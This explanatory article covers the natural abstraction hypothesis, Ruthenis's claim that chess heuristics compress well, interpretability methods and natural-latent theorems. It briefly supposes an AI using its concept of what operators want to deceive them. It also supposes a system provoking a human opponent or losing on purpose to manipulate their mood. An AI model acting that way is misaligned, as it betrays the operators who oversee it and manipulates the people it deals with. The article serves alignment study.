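# The natural abstraction hypothesis and whether learned components, such as a chess heuristic, compress well

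## What the natural abstraction hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis is a conjecture from AI alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The conjecture is that very different learners, such as human brains and artificial neural networks, come to use roughly the same high-level concepts because the physical world can be summarized briefly in some ways but not others. If it is true, a machine that learned about the world in its own way would still end up with something like the human concepts of a tree, a car or a gas.

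John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, presented the hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) as an empirical claim that nobody yet had the tools to test. The entry *Natural abstractions* in an online review of AI safety research estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work on it directly. In 2022 Thane Ruthenis, who also writes on alignment, applied the hypothesis to chess heuristics, meaning learned components that look at part of what a system knows and recommend moves. Ruthenis concluded that such a heuristic should "compress well" because it would need to read only the chess-related part of the system's knowledge. That conclusion requires some steps beyond the hypothesis, which itself combines several claims.

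### What a natural abstraction is

In this literature, an abstraction is a summary that leaves out most of a thing's detail and keeps what matters for some purpose. For Wentworth, that purpose is predicting other things at a distance from the one being summarized.

A gas is the standard example. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and a complete mechanical description needs six numbers for each, three for position and three for velocity. An engineer who wants to know how hard the air pushes on a piston works with temperature, pressure and volume. If she knows how much gas there is, she can calculate any one of these from the other two using the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, where N is the number of molecules and k is Boltzmann's constant.

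Wentworth's 2021 post gives chaos as a major reason the engineer can ignore the rest. The molecules are like balls bouncing around a closed box without losing energy. A tiny uncertainty about one ball's position grows with every collision, until knowing the starting positions is useless for prediction. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box never change, so knowing them remains useful. For the simplest gases, these quantities also determine the temperature and pressure, which is why the engineer's description works.

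The same idea has a compact mathematical form. Let X be the full state of one system, Y the state of something far away, and f(X) a summary of X. The summary is complete for this purpose if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)),

that is, if someone who already knows f(X) gains nothing further about Y by learning the rest of X. The summary is low-dimensional if f(X) consists of far fewer numbers than X. "Far away" need not mean metres. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth describes a series of nested shells around a system, such that the inside can affect the outside only by passing through each shell in turn. Things are far away if they lie beyond many shells, in space or in time.

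### Three claims in one

Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three sub-claims:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of learners find and use approximately the same summaries.

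He counts the first two claims as empirical. To test them, he proposed simulating a realistic system in detail, working out what information reaches its distant parts, counting the dimensions of that information, and checking whether people recognise the result. He considers convergence more mathematical, to be addressed with theorems as far as possible, and with experiments that train a learner in a simulated world with known abstractions and then look for those abstractions inside the learner. The project's eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that would list the natural abstractions of any environment. Much of the time since has gone into theory. In *The Plan*, a progress report from 2025, Wentworth writes that 2023 and 2024 were spent mostly on natural latents, a mathematical definition of a concept that different learners could share.

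The three sub-claims are logically separate, and any of them could be false while the others hold.

Wentworth gives three examples of abstractability, the first sub-claim. An electrical engineer can reduce a resistor to V = IR, a gear matters to the rest of a gearbox only through its angle of rotation, and an experimenter can reproduce the speed of a sled on a slope by controlling perhaps a dozen variables out of billions. The sled is the strongest evidence of the three, because engineers design gears and resistors to behave simply, while nobody designed friction. The first sub-claim would be false if such cases were the exception and most systems were more like a computer's storage drive, where any one bit out of billions may change what happens on the other side of the world. The other two sub-claims would still hold for the minority of systems that have short summaries, since people and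 machines could still agree on concepts for those.

Human-compatibility could fail on its own if powerful AI systems all arrived at the same picture of the world and it was not the human one. Something close to this worry divides Wentworth from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky expects AI systems to use concepts "fundamentally alien" to human ones, at least where it matters. (This is Wentworth's reading of Yudkowsky, and he offers it as a guess.)

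The gap is narrower than it sounds, because Wentworth restricts the claim to "most human concepts" in slides for a talk at the Topos Institute. One disputed concept is "easy to understand", which plainly depends on who is doing the understanding. Wentworth returned to the argument under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* a year and a half later and wrote that his immediate reaction was to agree that an AI would not use this concept internally as people do, though he also saw an argument on the other side.

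Convergence is the sub-claim that critics attack most directly. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, challenges it with a thought experiment about a board of 6 × 6 pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor around the board and can flip the colour of the pixel beneath it. Player A earns a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Player B earns a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4 × 4 square. Both must fit their strategy into a short program, so neither can store a separate instruction for each of the 36 pixels. Player A therefore benefits from the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and Player B from "rim" and "middle". They end up with different concepts even though they share the same world, senses and memory limits. A player with unlimited memory would need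 no concepts, since it could list what to do at each pixel.

The essay concludes that learners share abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, constraints and goals, and that with so many conditions the hypothesis nearly amounts to the claim that identical systems think alike.

A defender of the hypothesis, replying under *Abstractions are not Natural*, keeps only one of those conditions in full: the learners must face mostly the same environment. Their senses may differ, although convergence then takes more ability. People cannot see infrared light or radio waves, yet both became useful concepts as human science advanced. Goals and constraints may also differ, provided that the goals reward general-purpose ability and the system has actually acquired it. Under those conditions, the defender counts a lack of convergence between systems with different goals among the clearest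 ways to refute the hypothesis. The defender's reasoning is that a system must use the natural abstractions to reason both efficiently and correctly. It could avoid them by using exponentially more computing power or data, or by being wrong. A narrow or weak system will typically use some of the natural abstractions and lack others.

The proviso excludes the pixel game, since neither player needs any general ability. It also makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a defender can always say that a system lacking some concept is too narrow to need it. A network that plays only chess is about as narrow as a capable system can be, so finding human chess concepts in it would be stronger evidence for the hypothesis than failing to find one would be against it.

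### One set of concepts or several

People who accept some form of convergence disagree about how much to expect. On the strong version, each environment has one definitive set of natural abstractions, and every sufficiently capable learner ends up able to use nearly all of it. On the weaker version, there is a limited stock of useful abstractions, and different learners may settle on different ones. The weaker version is compatible with rival scientific schools describing the same phenomenon in different terms, but defenders of the strong version have to say that at least one school has not yet found the right concepts.

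The strong version, as stated in the reply to the pixel game, also requires natural abstractions to be discrete, with clear gaps between them. A gear's rotation speed is a plausible natural abstraction, and so is its temperature. But one could also track the speed multiplied by the temperature, or by the square root of the temperature, and so on through endless other combinations. If learners could settle on any of these, two of them might come arbitrarily close to agreement without ever meaning exactly the same thing. The strong version predicts instead that even narrow learners with different goals will draw on the same discrete abstractions. The proviso about general ability does not remove this prediction.

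Wentworth's best argument for a short list of candidate concepts is how quickly children learn. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits, and a rule for recognising apples classifies each one as "apple" or "not an apple", so the number of possible rules is 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000. Each labelled example rules out at most half of the remaining rules. A learner with no prior preference among the rules would therefore need around 2^1,000,000 examples. As Wentworth points out on AXRP, babies need only one or two, so they must start with very few candidates.

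That is good evidence for a short list in human heads, but much weaker evidence that the list comes from the world. The baby and the adult who says "apple" have the same kind of brain, which could be the source of their agreement. AI systems that learn from human text and photographs raise a similar difficulty. *An Ontology of Representations Limits of Universality* objects that present systems may be converging on the statistical traces of a human-scale world, filtered through human instruments and theories, rather than on reality itself. A language model with a human-like concept of a tree may have learned it from what people write about trees. A chess program that learns purely by playing against itself has no human games to copy, so a human concept inside it would be harder to explain this way.

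### Concepts and goals

Under the hypothesis, systems that share concepts can still have different goals. Two chess opponents have the same concept of checkmate, but each is trying to checkmate the other. An AI system with an accurate concept of what its operators want could use that concept to serve them or to deceive them.

The hypothesis relates less directly to human values. People mostly care about things like trees, windows and other people, and hardly at all about the fluctuations of quantum fields. If an AI system also represents the world in terms of trees and people, its designers have something definite to refer to when they specify an aim. They would still need a method for getting the system to adopt that aim, which the hypothesis does not supply.

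### How researchers look inside a neural network

Convergence concerns what learners use internally, so their behaviour alone cannot settle it. Two systems could make identical predictions by quite different means.

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, which are programs built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a fixed function to the result. Training adjusts the weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. An activation is the number a unit produces for a particular input, so it varies between inputs even though the weights are fixed after training.

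A world model is the part of a learned system that represents the state of its environment and how that state changes. In a chess network, it would represent where the pieces are and how a move would change the board. A network doesn't need one to play, since a large enough table of positions and replies could produce the same moves.

To find out what a network represents, researchers often train a probe, a simple model that predicts a concept from the network's activations. For example, they might collect the activations for thousands of chess positions, label each position by whether White is in check, and fit a weighted sum of the activations to predict the label. If the probe also works on new positions, the activations contain that information in an easily readable form, though the network may not use it.

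Activation patching tests whether a network uses an internal activation. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces that activation with the one a different input produced, and watches the output. If the output changes accordingly, the network depends on the activation. Patching is needed because the claim is that learners both find and use the same summaries, and a successful probe supports only the claim that they find them.

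Both methods usually start from a concept the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder is useful when nobody knows what to look for. It is a second, smaller model that learns to express the network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then examine the inputs that activate each feature and try to name it, though they do not always succeed.

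These tools belong to interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, where the hypothesis matters a good deal. On AXRP, Wentworth describes neural networks as opaque arrays of numbers, too big for anyone to understand by inspection. If all three sub-claims hold, those numbers encode concepts that people already have, and the work consists largely of finding them and labeling them correctly. If only human-compatibility fails, researchers would first have to learn an unfamiliar set of concepts, but they could then reuse it across networks. If convergence fails, what they learn about one network may be of little use for understanding another.

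## The chess heuristic argument and what "compress well" means

Ruthenis's remark about chess is part of a longer argument about how trained systems come to have goals. In *Value Formation* (2022), he describes how an imaginary agent develops from a bundle of simple habits into a capable planner with its own goals. At one stage the planner has to work out what the habits are for, and Ruthenis expects it can because the habits "compress well". That phrase could refer to at least three properties, and his argument supports some of them much better than others.

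### The agent in the argument

Ruthenis represents the agent's environment as a causal graph, a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each turn, the agent observes some variables, sets others through its actions, and receives a reward that depends on still others. A training process then adjusts the agent. Ruthenis assumes this process is greedy, meaning that it makes only small changes that immediately improve performance. He counts both evolution and the usual method of training neural networks as greedy.

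When the story begins, training has already given the agent a world model, which is also a graph. It has several levels, so it can contain a variable for a spider as well as variables for atoms, even if the environment itself consists only of atoms. Training has also given the agent a set of heuristics. Ruthenis writes a heuristic as

h : Mₛ → Aₛ,

where Mₛ is some subset of the variables in the world model and Aₛ is some subset of the actions. The heuristic takes the current values of Mₛ and returns a recommendation about Aₛ. Together, the heuristics do much better than chance, earning perhaps half of the possible reward, but the environment is too complicated for fixed habits to be enough. Training therefore adds a planner, which Ruthenis calls general-purpose search. The planner takes the world model and a list of variables with desired values, and returns the actions that would bring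 those variables as close as possible to those values.

The planner can read the world model but not the heuristics, because their knowledge is procedural. The agent tends to act in a certain way in a certain situation, and nothing inside it records why. Training could make the heuristics readable, but each one would need many small changes. Ruthenis thinks training would more quickly make the planner good at reverse-engineering them. The planner would track when each heuristic activates, which ones activate together or suppress each other, and what happens when the agent acts on them. It could also simulate hypothetical situations to see how the heuristics respond.

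### From a narrow input to a proxy goal

Ruthenis thinks that how much the planner can learn this way depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, he finds it plausible that each heuristic centres on one natural abstraction or a sensible cluster of them, and does some local computation aimed at a locally sensible outcome. In his example, an active chess heuristic would work out its move using only the world model's facts about the current game. He concludes that heuristics should compress well in general.

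Ruthenis would summarize a heuristic as a goal. Someone who knew the agent's whole history might describe a heuristic by the reward it earned during training, but the heuristic's mechanism may have nothing to do with that reward. Ruthenis imagines a heuristic that controls one variable, which then affects the reward through a chain of other variables that the heuristic ignores. Other causes interfere along the chain, so the heuristic controls that variable far more reliably than the reward. A planner that gathers statistics on the heuristic will therefore identify that variable as the heuristic's target. Ruthenis calls this a proxy objective and writes it as a pair of a variable in the world model and the value to keep it near.

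One person might play chess for prize money and another to impress a friend. The methods for playing well are the same for both, and they refer to things like checkmate and captured pieces rather than to money or friends. A planner studying either player's chess heuristics would summarise them as aimed at winning the game.

Ruthenis used a human version of the example in *Convergence Towards World-Models*, a post from earlier the same year. A grandmaster has many chess-specific heuristics that use only the part of the world model concerning the current game, including the moves both players have made and may make next. One heuristic might match a particular sequence of the opponent's moves to a memorised reply.

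*Convergence Towards World-Models* also explains why such a narrow input can't be taken for granted. Suppose an agent wants to control a variable two steps away. Its action affects an intermediate variable, which in turn affects the target, and both variables also have other causes. To choose the right action, the agent has to consider all of those causes and whatever will change them in the meantime. If every variable had three causes, a target ten steps away could depend on up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 present values.

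The exception is an environment where many of these influences reliably cancel out, so a high-level summary is enough. This is close to Wentworth's abstractability claim that most physical systems have low-dimensional summaries of what matters far away. The chess heuristic's narrow input therefore depends on the world having this structure, as well as on how the agent learns.

Chess, like a gear, is an unusually favourable case because people designed it. Its rules specify which facts determine the legal moves and the result. Nobody has specified which facts matter when deciding whether to accept a job, and a heuristic for that decision might need information from almost anywhere in the world model.

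### Three meanings of "compress"

The argument runs together three properties that a heuristic might have:

- Selective input: its output depends on only a small part of the information available to it.
- A short behavioural summary: some short rule predicts what it outputs, whatever its inner workings.
- A short mechanistic description: some short account explains how the weights and activations produce the output.

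A heuristic can use only part of the available information and still have no short summary of its behaviour. For example, the grandmaster's 10,000 memorised replies depend only on the moves played so far, but if they follow no pattern, no rule much shorter than the full list will reproduce them.

A component can also have a short behavioural description but a long mechanistic one. For example, "outputs 1 if White is in check, and 0 otherwise" fully describes the behaviour of a component that detects check. But the component might use hundreds of units, each of which recognises a few kinds of check and partly corrects the others' errors.

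To be useful to Ruthenis's planner, a summary must be short and also take little compute to apply. A program that tries every possible continuation to the end of the game and works backwards would play perfect chess, given an impossibly fast computer. The program is short because the rules of chess are short, but nobody could use it to predict a single opening move.

His definition of a heuristic does not settle which properties it has. *Convergence Towards World-Models* says the function inside a heuristic could return the same action every time, use a lookup table, run an algorithm that extracts the answer from the world model, or search the world model for actions that lead to some desired state. All of these fit h : Mₛ → Aₛ. The chess example adds that the heuristic's input is selective, since Mₛ covers only the current game.

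The context suggests that by "compress well" Ruthenis means that a heuristic's behaviour has a short summary. The planner observes the heuristics from outside and recovers a goal. But he expects a description of their mechanisms to be long. In *Value Formation*, he sees no pressure on heuristics to adopt a consistent internal format or to include any summary of how they work. In a later post, *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, he calls their internals "totally incomprehensible and ad-hoc", although he thinks researchers could interpret them one at a time.

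He reasons that modules need a common format only for what they exchange. Many parts of the agent read from the world model, so he expects its concepts to share a format that stays stable over time. A heuristic likewise has to accept inputs and return outputs in a form that other parts can handle. No other part reads the heuristic's intermediate steps, so training doesn't push them toward a tidier form.

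A commenter on *Value Formation* thought training would tidy up heuristics more than this. A system that learns to predict its own future would learn to predict its own heuristics, so it wouldn't be surprised, for example, to find itself stopping to stare at donuts on the way out of a shop. The commenter also expected pressure towards simplicity to make heuristics share machinery, and saw no reason for an agent to have five heuristics that each compute, in slightly different ways, whether it can reach the other side of a room.

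Ruthenis replied that self-prediction would be a separate process that models the heuristics from their visible behaviour without changing their internals. He agreed that heuristics might reuse one another's machinery, but expected the shared parts to be just as ad hoc. He thought nobody could look inside a heuristic and find a part that shows what it is optimising for.

Finding that a chess network computes its moves through a long, messy computation spread across its weights would fit Ruthenis's expectations. Finding short, tidy circuits instead would mean the network is more compressible than he predicts. Selective input and behavioural summaries are the places to look for evidence against his view.

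He has no proof for either half of this picture. The open problems at the end of *Value Formation* include proving that "heuristics" is a meaningful abstraction and proving that nothing pushes heuristics to become intelligible. He suspects that the first proof might be fairly easy if one starts from the natural abstraction hypothesis and assumes an environment of mostly isolated contexts, in each of which an agent can do well while ignoring the rest of the world. But that assumption nearly guarantees selective input, so the hard question becomes how much of the real world fits it.

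### Counting the bits

A hypothetical example shows how much reading only a few variables helps to shorten a heuristic's description. Suppose a world model contains 10,000 binary variables, and a heuristic reads ten of them and returns a yes or a no, such as whether to castle now. How many bits would it take to write this heuristic down?

Some of the bits specify which ten variables it reads. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose 10 variables out of 10,000, so specifying the choice takes about 111 bits, the base-2 logarithm of that number.

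The rest of the description specifies what the heuristic does with these variables. Ten binary variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. If the answers follow no pattern, the description must list one bit for each combination, or 1,024 bits. But the heuristic might instead add up a fixed weight for each true variable and answer yes if the total is above zero. With 8 bits per weight, describing that rule takes only 80 bits.

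| Heuristic | Choosing the inputs (bits) | Stating the rule (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of 10 variables | 111 | 80 | 191 |
| Arbitrary table over 10 variables | 111 | 1,024 | 1,135 |
| Weighted sum of all 10,000 variables | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Arbitrary table over all 10,000 variables | 0 | 2¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ | 2¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ |

A heuristic that reads only a few variables has a far shorter description than one that reads everything. But the two heuristics that read ten variables are equally selective, and the one with an arbitrary table has a description almost six times as long as the one with weights. The gap widens quickly with more inputs. For a heuristic that reads 20 variables, specifying which ones takes about 205 bits. The weights add 160 bits, while an arbitrary table adds 1,048,576.

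Tables with short rules are also rare. There are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible tables over ten variables, but fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of 1,000 bits or less, so in any description language, fewer than one table in eight million can have a description that short. If learned heuristics do have short rules, something must favour those rules over the alternatives. Training might well do so, but this doesn't follow from the premise that each heuristic centres on a natural abstraction, because that premise is about which variables the heuristic reads.

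The numbers are far larger in real chess. Each of the 64 squares is either empty or holds one of twelve kinds of piece, six for each side, so there are 13⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10⁷¹, ways to fill the board. Most of these could never arise in a game, but knowing that a heuristic uses only the board still gives us very little information about how long its rule is.

People have looked hard for short rules in chess and have found approximate ones. Nobody knows a simple and exact function for evaluating a position and, according to a passage on a University of Vermont page, probably nobody ever will, because the rules of the game are arbitrary and complicated. Good players still make rough evaluations from the number and kind of pieces, the pawn formation, mobility and other features. The same page includes part of a hand-written evaluation function for Stockfish, a leading chess program. The function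 starts with the value of one side's pieces minus the value of the other's and then adds further terms, much like the weighted sum in the example.

Anyone who claims that a chess heuristic compresses well should therefore say how much error they allow. A short rule might predict most of the heuristic's outputs but need a long list of exceptions to cover the rest. Researchers usually define description length to include both the rule and the exceptions.

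Ruthenis's proxy goals have the same problem, because a goal can describe very well what a heuristic aims to achieve and still leave much of its behaviour unexplained. Picking out one variable from 10,000, such as "I win this game", takes about 13 bits, and giving its desired value takes one more, so about 14 bits summarise what all the chess heuristics are for. But beginners and grandmasters are both trying to win, and they play very different moves. In a position with 32 legal moves, it takes 5 bits to name the one a player chose. If knowing the player's goal narrowed the choice to four equally likely moves, naming the move would still take 2 bits, and similar amounts of information would be needed throughout the game.

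Different goals may also fit the same behaviour. Ruthenis imagines a planner inside an agent that has many heuristics for winning at chess. The planner might reasonably conclude either "I value winning at chess" or "I value winning". Both goals fit the agent's chess games, but they would lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. This is a serious limitation for alignment researchers, who usually want to know a system's goals so they can predict what it will do in new situations.

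### Who pays for the chess concepts

The count above leaves out the work of computing the world model's variables. A heuristic that reads the variable "White is in check" gets the answer in a single bit, but some other part of the system has to compute that bit. It must find the white king, check the rank, file and diagonals through its square for an enemy queen, rook or bishop with a clear line to it, and look for attacks by knights and pawns. Ruthenis's scheme counts this work as part of the world model.

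He presents that as an advantage. In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* he compares a heuristic to the reflex of closing one's eyes at a bright light. Such a simple rule can produce very complex behaviour if it responds to a highly abstract variable, because the world model has already done the difficult work of computing that variable. Simple rules are also easier to learn.

Storing concepts in a shared world model shortens the whole system when many heuristics use them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 chess heuristics all rely on the same ten concepts, and that each concept takes 2,000 bits to define. Storing the definitions once in the world model takes 20,000 bits, while giving every heuristic its own copy takes 2 million. But if only one heuristic uses a concept, moving its definition into the world model makes the heuristic look shorter without reducing the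 system's total length.

How well a heuristic compresses thus depends partly on where one draws the line between it and the world model, and neural networks have no predefined line between the two. In Ruthenis's own account, they aren't separate early in training. A circuit that detects cats contains its own knowledge of what cats look like, and a circuit that detects mice does the same for mice. The agent pools this knowledge later, since the presence of a cat changes the probability of finding a mouse.

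The commenter asked how an explicit world model would differ from a network in which the cat detector is simply connected to an animal detector. Ruthenis answered that the planner must be able to access the knowledge and use it flexibly. He counts only consistently formatted, consciously accessible knowledge as the world model, and he acknowledged that this definition is "kind of circular". The definition is also hard to apply when a network has no planner or nobody knows whether it has one.

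He concedes in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* that the evidence for a single, pooled world model in the AI systems of the time was mixed, since edits to one fact in a language model often failed to carry over to related facts. He suspects this was partly because researchers had failed to find the pooled model and partly because such a model becomes useful only in more capable systems. If he is wrong and the knowledge stays scattered, each heuristic's description will have to include more of the concepts it uses.

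### One heuristic or many

The same commenter asked about the original example, "Just one heuristic for all of chess?" Ruthenis answered that he had meant to add an aside saying that, in practice, a system would win at chess using many heuristics. Elsewhere in *Value Formation*, he describes an agent with many heuristics.

This makes selective input easier to test. A network trained only on chess receives only chess data, however it is organised internally, so the claim becomes informative for smaller components. A heuristic for spotting knight forks, in which a knight attacks two pieces at once, should depend on the knight, the squares it could reach and the pieces it would attack from there. If changing a distant pawn irrelevant to the fork often changed the heuristic's output, its input would be less selective than the argument suggests.

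The concession also makes it harder to draw conclusions about chess skill as a whole. That skill would consist of the heuristics plus whatever combines their recommendations. In Ruthenis's model, each heuristic sends its activation strength, a number, to a shared channel, and some function of all these numbers determines what the agent does. If the agent always follows the most strongly activated heuristic, that function is very short. But Ruthenis allows that it could be arbitrarily complex, perhaps amounting to a kind of negotiation between heuristics.

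A chess player made up of many heuristics could compress poorly even if each heuristic compresses well. For example, 1,000 heuristics at 191 bits each, as in the shortest row of the table, take 191,000 bits. If every pair also needed its own 8-bit adjustment for cases where the two conflict, the 499,500 adjustments would take about 4 million more bits.

If researchers can divide a network any way they like, they will probably find some small pieces that are easy to describe, and they risk calling those pieces heuristics whether or not the network works that way. A proof that heuristics are a meaningful abstraction might help by showing which divisions reflect how the network really works. Until there is such a proof, experimenters have to justify their choice of components separately, for instance by showing that removing a component damages one particular ability and leaves others intact.

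### Playing chess during an argument

In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, Ruthenis describes a case that seems to work against his own example. An AI system has learned to play chess and to argue with people. If it never does both at once, it can use a separate model for each. But suppose it argues with someone while playing chess against them. The opponent's strategy may reveal something about how they think, which helps in the argument. A heated exchange may distract them from the board. Winning or losing may change their mood, and therefore which arguments will persuade them. The system could even win more easily by provoking them.

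Ruthenis uses the case to argue for a unified world model, in which a change in one place affects predictions everywhere else. But the case also complicates the idea of a heuristic that extracts only the data relevant to the current game, because if the opponent is losing their temper, that is relevant to the game.

Ruthenis had already noticed a tension of this kind in *Value Formation*. The proof he hopes for would rely on mostly isolated contexts, but his case for a unified world model relies on everything being correlated with everything else. He thinks the two are probably compatible, because working out the state of the world and choosing actions within it are very different processes.

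Applied to the chess match, the distinction gives a fairly good defence of the narrow heuristic. The world model takes in the argument and revises its forecast of the opponent's next moves, perhaps by making a blunder more likely. The heuristic then reads the board and the forecast. This matches the grandmaster example, in which the heuristics look at the moves that both players may make as well as the moves they have made. In the notation used earlier for natural abstractions, the defence requires that

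P(move | board, forecast, argument) = P(move | board, forecast).

In principle, an experimenter could check this by changing the argument while holding the system's internal representations of the board and the forecast fixed. The recommended move should then stay the same. If the move changes, the heuristic is getting information from the argument through something other than those representations.

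The defence covers only the choice of move. Deciding to start a quarrel to win a game requires considering chess and conversation together, and Ruthenis leaves that to the planner. The planner may also override the chess heuristics, for example by losing on purpose to put the other person in a good mood. So the system's chess moves might depend on the conversation even if every chess heuristic ignored it. A language model that plays chess during a conversation is in this situation, unlike a network trained only on chess.

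## Mathematical results on shared abstractions

The test suggested for the chess match was to hold the board and the forecast fixed and see whether the argument still affected the move. This is a test of conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once certain others are known, learning one doesn't help predict the other. The main theorems on natural abstraction use this idea to show when two learners that make the same predictions must also share a variable, even if they differ in other ways.

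### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain its data but that does not appear in the data. The bias of a coin is an example, since people observe heads and tails and have to infer the bias. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, take data that come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and call a latent variable natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other given the latent.
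- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Mediation requires the latent to contain everything the two parts have in common, and redundancy excludes anything private to one part. Temperature roughly meets both conditions for two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and someone who knows that reading learns almost nothing about the molecules in one chunk by studying those in the other.

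Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and someone flips it 500 times and then another 500 times. The flips are independent given p, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds approximately, because the fraction of heads in each batch estimates p and the two estimates will usually be similar. Each has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/500), which is about 0.022 when p is near one half. The bias p is therefore approximately natural.

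If every value of p was equally likely beforehand, the first batch provides about 3.9 bits of information about p. The second batch would add nothing if the two were exactly redundant, but they are only approximately so, and it adds about half a bit because doubling the number of flips shrinks the error by a factor of √2. With longer batches, the second still adds about half a bit, but this is a smaller share of the total.

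Replacing the unknown bias with the observed frequency of heads ruins the result. If the 1,000 flips included exactly 507 heads and the first batch had 260, the second must have had 247. Someone who knows the total can work out either batch's count from the other, so the batches are no longer independent. The first batch doesn't determine the total either. An earlier post of the same name, *Natural Latents* (2023), gives a version of this example with dice and warns that the subtlest mistakes in using the theory tend to come from this point. The estimate has to stay uncertain because the last few digits of the exact frequency depend on details specific to each batch.

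### Why a shared variable has to carry over

The central theorem applies to data with two parts, X₁ and X₂. Let R be a variable that can be computed from either part alone, so that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Let M be any variable such that X₁ and X₂ are independent given M. Then M determines R.

The proof is short when R takes separate values, such as whole numbers. Fix a value m of M. Because X₁ and X₂ are independent given m, so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). But these are two copies of R, and they are always equal. Therefore

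P(R = r | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = P(R = r | m)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. So given m, one value of R has probability 1 and all the others have probability 0, which means that M determines R.

The 2023 post *Natural Latents* compares M to a pipe between the two parts of the data. If the pipe is the only connection, any information found at both ends must also be in the pipe.

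Real data never fit this exactly, so the theorem would be of little use if small errors broke it. They don't. Suppose X₁ and X₂ still share ε bits of information after M is known, and suppose that seeing X₁ leaves δ₁ bits of uncertainty about R, while seeing X₂ leaves δ₂. Write H(R | M) for the uncertainty about R that remains for someone who knows M, and I(A; B | M) for the information A and B share given M. Then

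H(R | M) ≤ δ₁ + I(R; X₁ | M) ≤ δ₁ + I(X₁; X₂ | M) + I(R; X₁ | X₂, M) ≤ δ₁ + ε + δ₂.

The first step splits the uncertainty about R into the part that knowing X₁ removes and the part that remains, which is at most δ₁. The second step bounds the information R shares with X₁ by the sum of two terms. The first term is the information X₂ shares with X₁, which is at most ε. The second is the information R and X₁ still share once X₂ is known. This is at most δ₂, because it can't exceed the uncertainty about R that remains given X₂.

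Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, records whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Let R be the more common result in the first batch. The first batch determines R, and the second predicts it well unless the coin is close to fair, leaving an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Given the bias, the two batches are exactly independent. The general form of their theorem counts the larger redundancy error twice and guarantees that the bias predicts R to within about 0.12 bits. The inequality above tightens this to 0.058 bits, a result they leave as an exercise. A direct calculation gives about 0.041 bits, so the tighter bound is fairly close to the actual value.

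The winner is not a natural latent, even though observers can easily determine it, because it captures too little of what the two batches share. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and knowing who won the first batch accounts for slightly less than one bit.

### Translating between two agents

Wentworth and Lorell use the theorem to ask when one agent's concepts must be expressible in another's. Alice and Bob each build a model of the same environment. They divide the data into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂, and make the same predictions about them. Each has a latent variable that accounts for everything the two parts have in common, and nothing else is known about Bob.

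If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, by the theorem with her latent as R and his as M. Conversely, if Alice wants this guarantee whatever latent Bob uses, hers must be natural. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is known, X₂ gives no further information about it. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent must be a function of X₂ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

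In this sense, the natural latent conditions are the most general ones that guarantee translation. The proof that they are sufficient looks more useful than the proof that they are necessary, which depends on allowing a Bob who "explains" his data by memorising half of it. A learner with limited memory couldn't do that with a photograph, let alone a lifetime of experience. If Bob had to be a realistic learner, a weaker condition might be enough. Wentworth and Lorell allow for this by stating the result "absent further constraints".

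The guarantee also holds in only one direction. Alice's temperature is a function of Bob's latent even if Bob's latent contains more than the temperature of the gas, such as the position of every molecule or last week's rainfall in Honolulu. The two latents determine each other only when both are natural, as Celsius and Fahrenheit temperatures do.

A learner's knowledge can determine a concept without the learner storing that concept separately. A reviewer of the 2023 post *Natural Latents* imagines a learner with so much computing power that it replaces the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of kinds of tree. The theorem still holds, because the catalogue determines whether something is a tree. But a researcher looking inside this learner might find no single place where "tree" is stored. The reviewer thinks this matters little for communication, since the learner could work out what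 someone means by "tree", but matters more for interpretability.

### When there is nothing natural to find

The theorems show what follows if a natural latent exists, but not that one exists. In the exact case, Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent exists only if some fact is fully recorded in both parts of the data and the parts are otherwise unrelated.

If every combination of values of X₁ and X₂ is possible, however unlikely, then f₁(a) must equal f₂(b) for every a and b, so both functions are constant and the latent contains no information. Such a latent can satisfy mediation only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. Almost any measurement has some chance of error, so interesting exact natural latents will be rare in practice, and real applications depend on the approximate version.

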